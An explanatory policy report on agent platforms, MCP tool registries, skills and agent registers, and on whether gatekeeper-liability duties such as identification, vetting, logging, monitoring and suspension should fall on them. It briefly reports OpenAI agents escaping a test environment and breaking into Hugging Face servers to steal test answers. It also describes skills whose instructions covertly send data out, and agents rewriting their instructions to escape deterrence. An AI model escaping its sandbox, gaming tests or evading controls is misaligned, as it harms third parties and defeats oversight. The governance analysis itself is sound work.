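# Agent Platforms and Registries as a Governance Chokepoint for Autonomous AI

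## What are agent platforms and tool registries, and what do they do?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses a series of actions and carries them out with tools to reach a goal that a person has set. A chatbot can explain how to buy a pump seal, but an agent can find one, order it and pay for it. A business can build its own system for running agents or rent one from an agent platform, a hosted service on which customers build, run and connect agents. The tools often come from a tool registry, a public catalogue of add-ons that other people have written.

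Some researchers and lawmakers want to place safety duties on these intermediaries. They reason that there are fewer platforms than businesses using agents, and that platforms see more of what agents do than the companies that train the models. If so, platforms are a chokepoint, meaning that many actors must go through them and a rule applied there reaches all of those actors. Whether that is right depends a good deal on which company's machines handle which part of an agent's work.

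### The companies behind an agent

The chain starts with the model developer, the company that trains the AI model. A language model by itself only takes in text and produces more of it. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes the loop that turns it into an agent. A program asks the model what to do, runs the tool the model picks, feeds the result back, and repeats.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has offered three ways to run that loop. With the basic interface it opened to developers in 2023, each request returns one turn of the model, and the customer's own program decides what happens next. The Claude Agent SDK is a downloadable kit with a ready-made loop, which the customer runs wherever it likes. That makes it an agent framework, like the open-source packages LangGraph and CrewAI. Claude Managed Agents is a platform, where the customer defines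 the task, the tools and the limits, and Anthropic runs the loop on its own infrastructure.

Customers of the hosted service, which is still in beta, can keep code execution on their own machines, and Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* also lists a version in which they run the whole service themselves. So two businesses on the same platform can leave very different amounts of the work to the company that sells it.

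The tool provider publishes or operates something the agent can use, such as a parts catalogue or a payment service. The deployer is the business or person that puts the agent to work for its own purpose. The user gives the agent instructions, and is often the deployer's employee or customer. The affected third party has none of these roles but is still affected by what the agent does, like a supplier that ships a mistaken order.

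Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, draw a similar chain, though they use "deployer" for a firm in the middle that adapts a model and "user" for the business at the end. They conclude that nobody in the chain has a complete picture. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not what people will use them for, and the businesses at the far end have the opposite problem. That is awkward for anyone who hopes to find one well-informed party to regulate. But their chain gives the platform no place of its own, so it leaves open whether a company that runs the loop for thousands of deployers would know more than the rest. (Microsoft, which sells an agent platform, helped to fund the research.)

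### MCP, tool registries and skills

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Without a common standard, every pairing of agent and tool would take custom work. New America's policy brief *AI Agents and Memory* compares MCP to USB-C, the plug that fits many devices.

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the AI application is called the host, and a program that offers a tool is called a server. Servers can run locally or remotely. The MCP documentation gives the examples of a file-reading server on the user's own computer and a server that the software company Sentry operates remotely. A tool call is a short message containing the tool's name, such as "search", and an input, such as "otters". The server then sends back a result. According to the MCP design principles, the full conversation stays with the host, and a server receives only the context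 it needs.

MCP is widely used. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) team counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build MCP support into their agent products. Downloads are a poor measure of agents in use, since automated systems can fetch the same kit repeatedly. Wide adoption does not make MCP a chokepoint, because it is a shared standard and messages between a host and a server do not pass through systems run by its maintainers.

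The closest thing to a central registry is the official MCP Registry, which the Model Context Protocol (2025) team launched in preview on 8 September 2025. Each entry gives a server's name, where to get it and how to start it, but the registry does not host the tools themselves. An entry for a weather tool might point to a package on npm, a large public store of JavaScript code. The registry ties each name to a verified GitHub account or web domain, so a stranger cannot publish under somebody else's name. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the registry leaves code scanning to the package stores and to the marketplaces that copy its listings. AI applications are supposed to get listings from those marketplaces, not directly from the registry.

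Once someone has installed a tool or saved its address, the agent calls the tool directly, without going through the registry. If the registry's maintainers later discover that the tool steals passwords, they can delist it, which stops people from finding it through the registry. The package stays on npm until npm removes it, and copies on people's machines keep working.

Besides tools, which let them take actions, agents also fetch skills, which tell them how to do a job. The Agent Skills project defines a skill as a folder containing a file of written instructions and, optionally, some code. When an agent starts up, it loads only the name and short description of each skill. When a task seems to match, it reads the full instructions, follows them, and runs any code. For example, a company might write a purchasing skill that tells the agent to get three quotes, check the list of approved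 suppliers, and enter the right cost code.

Anthropic devised the format and released it as an open standard in December 2025. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, found the specification short enough to read in minutes and "quite heavily under-specified". That looseness is a problem for anyone who has to vet skills. Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, class skills as only partly checkable before use. They class tools as checkable, because a tool declares its inputs and outputs in a fixed form. Even for tools, this check can confirm only that a tool accepts a part number and returns a price, for example, and not what else the code does with the part number.

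### One order, from request to payment

An imaginary bottling company needs a new pump seal. Its purchasing agent runs on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the agent platform of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The platform functions in this example are real and are described in AWS's *Overview*.

Some weeks earlier, the company's programmer wrote the agent with LangGraph and looked for a tool that searches parts catalogues. She found one in a marketplace that copies its listings from the MCP Registry and entered the tool's address in AgentCore, after which the registry had no further role.

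The maintenance manager types a request for the agent to buy a 40 mm seal for the pump, for under €200 and delivered by Friday. Amazon's system receives the request and opens an isolated session for it. The agent's code, running on Amazon's machines, sends the model the request and a list of available tools. AgentCore works with models both inside and outside Amazon's own model service, so the text may stay with Amazon or go to the servers of a developer such as OpenAI, depending on which model the company has chosen.

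The model outputs a tool call, a search for 40 mm pump seals, which goes back to Amazon and passes through a component called the gateway. There, AgentCore can intercept every tool call before it runs and check it against a set of rules. For example, the rules might let the agent search and place orders, but not orders above €200. So a commercial product can already stop an agent mid-task. But in the product AWS sells, the customer writes the rules, so the bottling company sets the limits on its own agent. A legal duty on platforms would mean Amazon adding rules that the customer did not ask for.

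The gateway forwards the search to the tool provider's server, which returns four offers. The provider learns little more than that somebody wants a seal. Amazon's system passes the offers to the model, which chooses one, and a second tool call goes to the supplier's ordering system with a login that AgentCore supplies. The supplier receives an order from a known account and may have no way of telling that software placed it.

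Then the agent pays. AWS lets AgentCore look after an agent's credentials for outside services, among them the payment company Stripe, so the third call goes to Stripe. Stripe's systems and the company's bank handle the money, and either can decline the charge for reasons of its own. (AgentCore also has a payments feature with spending limits built in. AWS designed it for the very small sums that agents pay for access to data and other tools, which is not how anyone buys pump seals.)

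This one purchase involved the systems of Amazon, a model developer, a tool provider, a supplier, a payment processor and a bank. Only Amazon's systems handled the request at every stage before the money moved, which makes it reasonable to see agent platforms as a chokepoint. But the programmer could have run the same LangGraph code on an office computer. The supplier and Stripe would have received the same calls, and no agent platform would have been involved.

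### Platforms, tool registries and agent registers

People now use the word "registry" for things that have little in common, which makes proposals for regulation confused too. One way to distinguish these things is to ask what would happen if each went offline.

If an agent platform fails, the agents it runs stop. The three big cloud companies each sell an agent platform. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) dates the general release of Amazon's AgentCore to October 2025, the public preview of Microsoft's identity system for agents on Azure AI Foundry to November 2025, and the announcement of Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform to April 2026.

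If a tool registry fails, people have trouble finding new tools, but agents that already have their tools keep working. The MCP Registry is the public example. Companies also keep private catalogues. AWS sells one called the AWS Agent Registry, which lists an organisation's agents, skills and MCP servers, according to AWS's *Key capabilities*. It is a catalogue for finding things, as is the Almanac, which belongs to Agentverse, a Fetch.ai platform that hosts and lists agents. Each Almanac entry gives an agent's address and abilities. Dey and Viradecha cite a count of more than 36,000 agents in the Almanac in early 2026.

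An agent register links an agent's identifier to the person or company answerable for it. If the register failed, agents would keep running, but a shop or a tax office could no longer check whom an agent was acting for. Estonia has come closest to building one. The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (June 2026) set out a plan for "AI ID codes" for agents acting for people, companies or organisations. For example, an agent might have permission only to view data, or to make payments up to a set limit.

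By late October the plan had become narrower. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), the draft would tie each code to a person in a shared register, but at first only individuals could take part, with one agent each. The bottling company could not have registered its purchasing agent. Cybernetica, an IT company that helped to design Estonia's digital state, sent in 11 pages of criticism, and no ministry approved the draft by the deadline. Cybernetica's Arne Ansper objected that registration alone does not make an agent secure, and that an agent would also need strong authentication and a way to sign. This seems right, because a code alone doesn't prove who is behind an agent.

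In the United States, Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Its provisions include a registry of trusted AI agents at the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). This registry would identify trusted agents rather than catalogue tools.

### The argument for regulating the middle

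Supporters of safety duties for platforms need five things to be true, and true of the same activity. A platform with a perfect view of its own customers is no help with agents that run somewhere else. The case for tool registries is weaker from the start, because a registry can refuse to list a tool but is absent when the tool runs. Set out as premises, the argument goes like this:

1. Platforms are few, so that a rule placed on them reaches far more deployers than a regulator could pursue one at a time.
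2. Platforms see what others miss, because they handle an agent's instructions and its actions together, while most other parties handle a fragment.
3. Platforms can stop harm, by blocking a tool call, suspending an agent or cutting off a tool early enough to matter.
4. Governments can make platforms do so, through law or liability, at a tolerable cost in wrongly blocked customers and in power handed to private companies.
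5. Blocked users will not simply leave, whether for a laxer platform or for a self-hosted stack, meaning a framework, tools and sometimes a downloadable model that they run on machines of their own.

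## When does it make sense to hold an intermediary responsible for what others do?

The case for regulating agent platforms is a new version of an old argument about accountants. A company that wants to deceive its investors usually needs an accountant to approve its books, so a law that punishes careless accountants can stop frauds that a law against fraud alone would miss. In *Gatekeepers*, Reinier Kraakman (1986) called this gatekeeper liability, which falls on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with wrongdoers. He asked when the law should impose it on people who neither committed the misconduct nor gained most from it.

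### Four conditions for gatekeeper liability

Kraakman set four conditions, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, later applied to the internet:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no workable penalty on the wrongdoers deters it.
2. Intermediaries do not have enough reason of their own to stop it.
3. They can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go.
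4. Legal rules can get intermediaries to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Suppose a fraudster opens an account on an agent platform and sets up an agent to send fake invoices to thousands of small firms. The fraudster is the obvious person to punish. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) starts from the same point, because a wrongdoer can avoid the harm without spending anything, while a platform has to pay for staff and software to catch it. But the fraudster may be anonymous, abroad or broke, in which case the threat of a lawsuit is no deterrent and the first condition holds. It does not hold if the bottling company's agent orders forty pump seals instead of one. The supplier knows who its customer is and can send it the bill, so there is no need to involve Amazon.

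The second condition depends largely on who gets hurt. A platform has some commercial reason to protect its own users, who might leave, and far less to protect bystanders. The firms that get the fake invoices are bystanders, and the fraudster is a paying customer. Spier and Van Loo give the example of Pornhub, which hosted videos from a studio that had tricked women into appearing in pornography. Many of the women asked Pornhub to take the videos down, but it left them online. When 22 women sued the studio, the court awarded them $12.8 million in damages, but the studio had moved money offshore and declared bankruptcy.

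Even a willing gatekeeper is not much use if wrongdoers can go around it. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company whose software people used to swap copyrighted files. Zittrain observed that the defeat had no practical effect on the distribution or use of such software. Newer file-sharing programs often had no central service that anyone could sue or shut down. Similarly, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy*, rules for established companies in markets that are easy to enter may just shift activity to less scrupulous ones. The invoice fraudster could also download an agent framework and run it on a rented server. The third condition depends on how many people would bother, which is a factual question.

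How hard it is to detect misconduct depends on what the law requires the gatekeeper to do. Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn people away using a simple test, from chaperones, who watch a client closely over time, and whistleblowers, who report what they find to the authorities. An accountant makes a decent chaperone because she knows the client's business. Zittrain thought the role would be much harder for the operator of an online message board, who would have to judge whether strangers' accusations were true.

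An agent platform can see more than a message board can, since it handles both the instructions and the tool calls. But an instruction to send 3,000 invoices isn't enough to identify fraud, because an honest billing company would give its agent the same instruction. Checking new customers against a list of known fraudsters would take less work, since the platform wouldn't need to understand invoices.

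Having several gatekeepers is also a problem. The pump seal order passed through Amazon, Stripe and a bank, and each might assume that another was doing the checking. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, an article on securities law, identifies gaps that appear when firms split the work, and compares the gatekeepers to people who jointly cause an injury. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a proposed remedy, borrowed from anti-money-laundering rules, in which gatekeepers report to regulators. For agents, those reports would at least give regulators a chance to combine what each gatekeeper saw.

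### When liability helps, and when it backfires

Spier and Van Loo think US law shields platforms far too much. In their view, liability does the most good when wrongdoers cannot pay, when victims are bystanders or cannot judge the risk, and when the platform could prevent the harm at a tolerable cost. These conditions are close to Kraakman's, but Spier and Van Loo add that courts should ask what a platform could do rather than what it has done so far.

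In the 1990s, one court ruled that the online service CompuServe, which it believed did not screen users' posts, was not responsible for them. Another held its competitor Prodigy responsible because it did screen them. The rulings gave other services a reason to stop screening. A law that put duties only on agent platforms with a gateway for checking tool calls, like the one in Amazon's AgentCore, would similarly give platforms a reason to remove the gateway.

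Liability can also make a platform block too much. Spier and Van Loo imagine a platform hosting a bad actor who does 40 units of harm to others, gives users 15 units of benefit and earns the platform 10. The harm exceeds the combined benefit of 25, so society is better off without the bad actor, and a platform that has to pay the full 40 will remove it. If the platform earns 30 instead, the combined benefit is 45 and society is better off if the bad actor stays, but the platform will still remove it because it would earn 30 and owe 40.

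Spier and Van Loo propose charging the platform for the harm minus the users' benefit, which comes to 25. The platform then removes an account that earns it 10 and keeps one that earns it 30. But a court would have to estimate what everyone else gains from an account, and victims might recover less than they lost. Spier and Van Loo accept that getting damages right will not be easy.

In that example the platform knows which account is harmful, but usually it doesn't. In *An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability* (Grimmelmann and Zhang, 2023), a platform knows only the probability that a given item is harmful. It can remove the item, leave it up, or pay to find out.

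A hypothetical example shows why this matters for agents. A platform has 100 new customers it can't tell apart, each paying €10. Two are fraudsters who will each do €1,000 of damage, and the other 98 would each get €90 of value from the service beyond what they pay. If the platform is liable for all the damage, it would take in €1,000 and pay out €2,000, so it turns everyone away, and the honest customers miss out on €8,820 of value. If checking who is honest costs €5 per customer, the platform spends €500, keeps the 98 honest customers and makes €480. If checking costs €12 per customer, the total is €1,200, more than the €980 the honest customers pay, so the platform turns everyone away again.

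Agent platforms, unlike most social media, charge their customers, so this one could instead raise its fee to just over €20, and most of the honest customers might pay it. But Spier and Van Loo cite earlier research on guns that considers the case where criminals will pay more than hunters. As liability pushes the price up, hunters stop buying faster than criminals do, and the remaining buyers are more dangerous on average. A fraudster who expects to steal thousands of euros won't mind a higher fee either. Higher charges can also hurt those the liability is meant to protect. *Platform Liability and Innovation*, by Madio, Lefouili and Jeon, models an online shop that becomes liable for products that infringe brands' rights. If the shop responds by raising its commission, the brands may innovate less.

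There is some evidence of over-blocking and withdrawal. After FOSTA, a 2018 US law, opened platforms to lawsuits over sex trafficking, some platforms removed legal sexual content along with illegal content. In the 1980s, many child car seat makers left the market during a wave of lawsuits against the car industry. Spier and Van Loo report both examples, but point out that withdrawal is a good outcome if a business was doing more harm than good.

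They are also not very worried about small firms. They cite a study of the United States between 1967 and 1980, which found that greater liability risk led to roughly 20 percent more small corporations. But small companies have less to lose in court, so some of the new ones may have been unable to pay for the harm they did. An agent platform in that position would have little reason to watch its customers.

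### Strict liability, negligence and notice

The amount of over-blocking is likely to depend partly on the legal rule. Under strict liability, the platform pays for the harm regardless of how careful it was. A firm that paid a fake invoice would only have to show that the fraudster's agent ran on the platform and caused the loss. Under negligence, the firm would also have to show that the platform failed to take reasonable care, for example by ignoring many complaints.

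Spier and Van Loo expect strict liability to bring more lawsuits, but simpler ones. They think it could be appropriate where serious harm is likely even if everyone takes reasonable care, and that negligence could be enough in more typical cases. They also expect a negligence rule to cause less over-blocking, which makes sense because a platform that isn't liable once it has taken reasonable care doesn't need to drop every customer who looks slightly odd.

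In the model in *Platform Safety* (Hua and Spier, 2023), the two rules lead to the same efficient precautions when consumers pay a positive price, as businesses generally do on agent platforms. But the model is about harm to the platform's own consumers, and the fake invoices go to strangers. Negligence also needs a standard of care. Accountants can look up what a proper audit involves, but a judge would have to work out how closely a reasonable platform watches its customers' agents while the products keep changing.

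A third option is a duty that begins only when somebody tells the platform about a problem. US copyright law works roughly this way. A site such as YouTube avoids liability for users' uploads if it did not know they infringed copyright and removes them quickly after a complaint. According to Spier and Van Loo, YouTube took more than 1.5 billion copyright actions in 2022, over 99 percent of them automated. They add that many commentators think platforms also take down lawful material to protect themselves.

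For agents, a notice rule is also slow. By the time a firm complains about a fake invoice, the money may be gone, though the complaint can still protect other firms if the platform closes the fraudster's account. Notice suits tool registries better because a malicious tool's listing, like a pirated film online, stays up until someone removes it. However, delisting a tool does not remove copies already installed.

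### A simple model of harm prevented

A rough formula shows how the practical conditions combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate:

share of harm prevented = coverage × detection × power to interrupt × (1 − displacement)

Coverage is the share of harmful agent activity that passes through the platforms subject to the duty. Detection is the share of that activity that the platforms recognise as harmful. Power to interrupt is the share of recognised activity they can stop in time. Displacement is the share of stopped activity that moves elsewhere and causes harm there.

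Suppose coverage is 0.7, detection is 0.5, power to interrupt is 0.8 and displacement is 0.3. Out of 100 equally harmful tasks, 70 run on platforms under the duty. The platforms recognise 35 of these and stop 28. About 8 of the 28 then go ahead elsewhere, so the duty prevents about 20 (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.20). About four-fifths of the harm still happens, even though none of the four numbers looks terrible by itself.

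The result can never be higher than the lowest of the numbers being multiplied. If only a tenth of harmful activity runs on platforms under the duty, then even perfect detection, instant blocking and no displacement would prevent only a tenth of the harm. A given increase also raises the result most when it is made to the lowest number. In the first example, raising detection from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the result to about 0.24, but raising the power to interrupt from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts it only to 0.22.

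The formula treats the four factors as independent, which is probably too generous. The most skilled fraudsters are likely to be both the hardest to detect and the quickest to leave. If they also do the most damage, stopping 20 percent of the tasks would prevent less than 20 percent of the harm.

However, the formula leaves out deterrence. Someone who expects to get caught may never start, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity. Better detection could therefore prevent more harm than the formula predicts, provided that getting caught means more than having to open a new account elsewhere. The formula also leaves out the value of evidence. A platform that fails to stop the fake invoices may still have a record of who opened the account, what the agent's instructions were and which tools it called, which investigators could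 use later.

The formula also doesn't count the people whom platforms block by mistake. Suppose the 100 harmful tasks are hidden among 100,000 tasks, and platforms wrongly flag 1 percent of the harmless ones they see. With coverage still at 0.7, they would flag 35 harmful tasks and about 700 harmless ones, or 20 false alarms for every real case. If a false alarm means that a pump seal arrives a day late, stopping a theft may justify those delays. False alarms are much harder to justify if the platform closes the account of a small business that does all its billing there.

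## What safety duties have been proposed for these intermediaries?

Researchers have proposed six main duties for the companies that stand between an agent and the rest of the world: identify the person behind an agent, vet tools and agents before listing them, keep logs, monitor agents while they run, suspend them, and report incidents. Amazon could carry out most of these duties for the agents on AgentCore, but many of the proposals would assign the work to someone else.

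Three proposals address agent platforms or tool registries. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) starts with "deployers", meaning companies that run agents or models as a service for users. This includes Amazon and OpenAI but not a bottling company that uses such a service. The paper offers options and does not call for immediate rules. Dey and Viradecha address platforms that host agents, and Tech Policy Press' *If an agent extension can act as you marketplaces need minimum duties* addresses marketplaces that list add-ons.

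Two proposals from August 2026 focus on other parties. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) rely on agent registers, the businesses that agents deal with, and model developers. Cowen and Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, consider rules for compute providers, which rent out the machines that agents run on, and for anyone who does business with an agent. Amazon is both a compute provider and an agent platform, but when it only rents out a server, it has no particular reason to know that an agent is running there.

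### Identifying the person behind an agent

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the test answers. Investigators eventually traced the agents to OpenAI. If the attacker had covered their tracks, or if nobody had been in charge of the agents, Hugging Face might have had no one to sue. Duties to identify agents are meant for such cases, and for the fraudster with the fake invoices.

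In the 2024 scheme, the company running an agent attaches an identifier to some of the agent's messages. Somebody has to decide which messages carry it, who can see it, and whether it points to one particular agent or shows only that an agent is involved. The identifier links to an "agent card", which might list the underlying model, the tools the agent can use and the people responsible for it. A regulator that received complaints about a scam could match the identifier on a transaction to the card and ask the company to investigate the agent or shut it down. A platform is well placed to attach identifiers and act on such requests, because the agent's messages already pass through its systems.

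In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity details linked to an agent, because details attached to a message are easy to strip out. They describe two steps: checking who somebody is, then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare the result to a car's number plate, which lets the authorities find the driver without revealing the driver's identity to every passer-by. Ordinary logins already do some of this, since a bank knows whose account an agent is using. But many websites identify their users only by a pseudonym, and agents dealing with each other have no comparable system.

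Hadfield and colleagues describe such an arrangement in more detail. Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Hendrycks and Wu work at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. The design came out of a workshop with 25 participants. Under this design, the bottling company would first register its purchasing agent with an independent register and show that it is answerable for the agent. The register would then issue a "pairwise pseudonymous identifier". In identity systems, "pairwise" usually means that each business the agent deals with sees a different identifier, so two suppliers couldn't discover that they share a customer by comparing records.

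The company would also file an agent profile. Its standard entries would be a "bill of materials" (the models, the tests they have gone through, and the agent's provider), the name of the person or company the agent acts for, and a statement of what the agent may do and who approved it. Other entries, such as the agent's purpose, would depend on the industry.

When the agent places an order, the supplier decides how much to check. For a €150 seal, the supplier might ignore the identifier or just confirm that it exists. For a €50,000 pump, it might check the register to see whether the agent is authorised to spend that much. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that agents should have to provide more information before opening a bank account, renting AI chips or synthesising biological materials. A neutral third party could hold the most sensitive records, including the link between the identifier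 and the company, and release them only through legal process after an agent has caused harm.

They think this could begin without a new law or public agency, because many of the technical standards exist or are on the way. The design gives the agent platform no special duty. Amazon might appear in the bill of materials, but the register would be responsible for identification and the supplier for checks.

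That should work where the business on the other side is careful and in a position to refuse. A bank can turn away an agent that has no identifier. The firms that get fake invoices are in a weaker position, because invoices from human suppliers don't come with an agent identifier either, and a fraudster's agent can send an ordinary email. In 2024, Chan and his co-authors similarly pointed out that agents could avoid the interfaces built for them and use a website as a person would. Making everyone prove that they are human would help, but Hadfield and colleagues would like to minimise that burden.

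Registering agents is also difficult because one agent can become a thousand copies or merge with another, and some may exist for only 20 milliseconds. Hadfield and colleagues say an identity system has to track which agent came from which, and what each may do. Their article does not explain how a register would do this at scale.

Identifying an agent's owner is of little use if the owner has no money to pay claims. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes a register with three levels. Basic registration gives an agent an identifier, and standard registration adds legal protections as an incentive to join. Full registration requires a surety bond, a guarantee that can pay claims if the agent's owner does not. However, the scheme relies on people wanting to join, and an invoice fraudster would have little use for the legal protections and good reason to avoid posting a bond.

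### Vetting tools and agents before listing them

Identifying an agent's deployer doesn't help when the deployer is the victim. If the bottling company's programmer installs a parts-search skill that also copies passwords, everybody already knows whose agent it is. Vetting is supposed to catch the skill before she finds it.

The Tech Policy Press proposal would set minimum duties for marketplaces. They would have to remove abusive extensions within a stated time, notify affected users, and ensure that disabling an extension stops it from running. Each marketplace would publish what share of its extensions have a verified publisher and a clear statement of the access they get, and how long it usually takes to disable and remove malicious extensions. Because companies can game such figures, marketplaces would also keep activity logs and version histories that an independent reviewer could sample.

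The official MCP Registry already verifies publishers, but delisting a malicious tool would not stop it from running. An agent platform with a gateway could block calls to that tool from all the agents it hosts, so this part of the proposal suits platforms better than public registries.

Checking what a skill does is harder than checking who published it. A proper check has to establish that the skill's code and written instructions do what its metadata declares. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that no existing scanner read all three parts, though it was proposing its own method. If the parts-search skill had harmless code but its instructions told the agent to email the company's supplier list to an outside address, an ordinary scanner for malicious code would miss the problem.

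The equivalent for agents, rather than tools, is certification. In the 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues, a certifier would make, verify and revoke claims about an agent, such as which tools it can access and how much autonomy it has. The certifier would need to revoke claims quickly, because an agent can change a good deal when its owner connects it to one more tool. Other agents or websites could refuse to deal with an agent that lacks certain safeguards, much as browsers warn people about insecure websites. According to CyberScoop, Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act includes a version of certification in which independent bodies certified by the Federal Trade Commission would vet agent vendors.

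### Keeping logs

Chan et al. (2024) want both tool providers and the companies that run agents to keep logs of what an agent received and did, since each can record things the other can't. Investigators can use these logs to work out whether a bad order came from the manager's request, the model's choice or a faulty tool. Under the proposal, the level of detail could vary from a summary of important actions to a full record for an agent in a high-risk setting.

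Logs can also reveal harm that nobody notices at the time. The 2024 paper gives the example of an agent that reads CVs, conducts interviews and decides whom to hire. A bias against some applicants might show up only across many companies and after a long time, so the records may have to outlast the agent by years.

Dey and Viradecha would require every hosted agent to have an action log that nobody can alter and a way to pass a decision to a human. Platforms could offer stricter versions for regulated industries. This is one of the few proposals that applies to agent platforms without adaptation. But the analysis behind it covers only one platform, Agentverse, and they accept that some of the gaps they found may not exist on others.

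The pump seal order would leave records with Amazon, the tool provider, the supplier and Stripe. Combining them would be much easier if they shared a format, and a logging duty that didn't specify one might produce many records that nobody could connect. Srinivasan (2026) points to OpenTelemetry, an open project that has published conventions for recording agents' actions, tool calls and decision points. She regards this as the kind of tracing that courts would need to determine liability.

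Customers may not want the records to exist. When Chan and his co-authors wrote in 2024, cloud companies already offered business customers model services that kept no logs or let them delete logs after a time. A purchasing agent's log contains a company's prices and suppliers, and a personal assistant's log might contain somebody's medical appointments. Data protection law may also apply, and a log that nobody can alter is hard to reconcile with a request to erase personal data. Chan and his co-authors suggest giving regulators only summary statistics where those are enough, and releasing records that identify a user only if investigators can show a compelling need or an independent adjudicator approves.

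### Monitoring agents while they run

Logging and monitoring are separate duties, and a platform can do either without the other. Chan and colleagues compare monitoring to a filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message without storing the conversation. Some of the cloud services that promised not to keep logs still screened for abuse in real time.

In their version, software checks each action as it happens and flags any that breaks a rule. The company running the agent can then pause it, ask the user to confirm, and perhaps inform the authorities. The user can ask for a human to review the decision. They think this works best for clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on certain tools. The software could also flag actions that would do a lot of damage if they went wrong, such as a very large payment or the launch of hundreds of sub-agents. Banks do something similar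 when they freeze an account after an unusual purchase.

Pausing an agent until its user confirms is a sensible way to deal with misunderstandings. If the purchasing agent tries to buy forty pump seals, the maintenance manager will refuse. But confirmation doesn't help when the user intends the harm, since the fraudster using the invoice agent will approve the 3,000 fake invoices. To protect strangers, a platform would have to judge the user as well as the agent, which is much more intrusive.

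Monitoring can also compare agents. One agent that raises a price is unremarkable, but if many raise their prices together, they may be colluding. Chan and colleagues suggest that identifiers could help a monitoring system work out which agents had interacted. A platform could look for collusion among its own customers' agents, but it would need competitors' data to detect collusion between its agents and theirs.

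It isn't clear that anyone can monitor agents well enough. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) doubts that the usual methods of supervising people who act for others will work on agents that operate at superhuman speed and make decisions that are hard to interpret. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) is more optimistic. It advises businesses to enforce their policies in the orchestrator, the component that coordinates an agent's steps, using limited permissions, approval steps and a record of each action. But it also says that software can't check every obligation, because some depend on organisations, laws or values.

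*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement of AI models in use, and found that fifteen already had a commercial technical basis in production. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, although a second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five. More importantly, a product on sale isn't necessarily good enough for a regulator. Ansari found that this readiness holds only if the company running the model cooperates and the user is not very capable. A legal duty on platforms might secure that cooperation, but it wouldn't address skilled users.

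### Suspending agents and refusing to serve them

A platform can suspend an agent it hosts, but not one running on someone's own computer. Several authors therefore look for ways to cut such agents off from the services they need. A bill in the US House of Representatives would let the Department of Homeland Security order top AI firms to slow or shut down dangerous models, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), but that power would apply to model developers.

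Shruti Rajagopalan, a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, has proposed a system that borrows from the rules for ships, aircraft and lorries. As outlined in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), it has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the agent's life, and suspension. It is meant to ensure that a human is always answerable. Under maritime law, authorities can act against a ship simply because it has no nationality. Rajagopalan would treat an unregistered agent in much the same way, and every law-abiding provider could refuse to serve it.

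Cowen and Pearson consider "untethered" agents, whose actions nobody can usefully trace to a legally accountable person or organisation. The agent's creator may have died, for example, or its owner may be an empty shell company. They ask whether making such an agent hold money that it could lose would improve its behaviour, as capital requirements make banks more cautious. They present this as an idea to explore, not a recommendation.

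Under one proposal, an agent would register, put up capital and receive a cryptographic credential, which it would have to present to rent computing power, open a bank account or do business. Anyone who dealt with an unregistered agent might become liable for what it did. If a registered agent caused harm, a court could seize its capital to compensate the victims. Where the possible damage is too large for an agent to cover, insurance could replace some of the capital, as it does for drivers.

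Cowen and Pearson acknowledge many problems with this. An agent would need money to register, so unless somebody lent it the money, it would already have been earning outside the system. It could pay a person to open an account on its behalf. It might rewrite its own instructions so that fines no longer deterred it. Checks at compute providers would work only while a few firms own most of the computing power, and would miss agents on private hardware. They conclude that the checks would mainly catch agents that were "mostly law-abiding to begin with".

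Making businesses liable for dealing with unregistered agents could also lead them to reject legitimate orders. The pump seal supplier may be unable to tell whether a person or software placed an order. If it could be held liable for an unknown agent's misdeeds, it might reject any order that looked automated, including the bottling company's. The over-blocking problem could then extend to every business that sells online.

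The economist James Broughel defended the general approach in a response to the essay later in August. He argues that an intermediary may be the only party the law can reach when there is no owner to fine and no office to raid. His support depends on the rule targeting conduct nobody defends and being made openly through legislation, unlike past US pressure on banks to drop lawful customers.

Broughel also proposes something that is not in Cowen and Pearson's essay, a small fee on each transaction an agent makes, collected from compute providers and payment processors. He bases the idea on spam. Sending ten million emails costs almost nothing, but a fee of a penny each would raise that to $100,000 without anyone having to decide which emails were spam. Email has no central point at which to collect such a fee, but Broughel thinks agents do because their transactions already go through companies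 that send bills.

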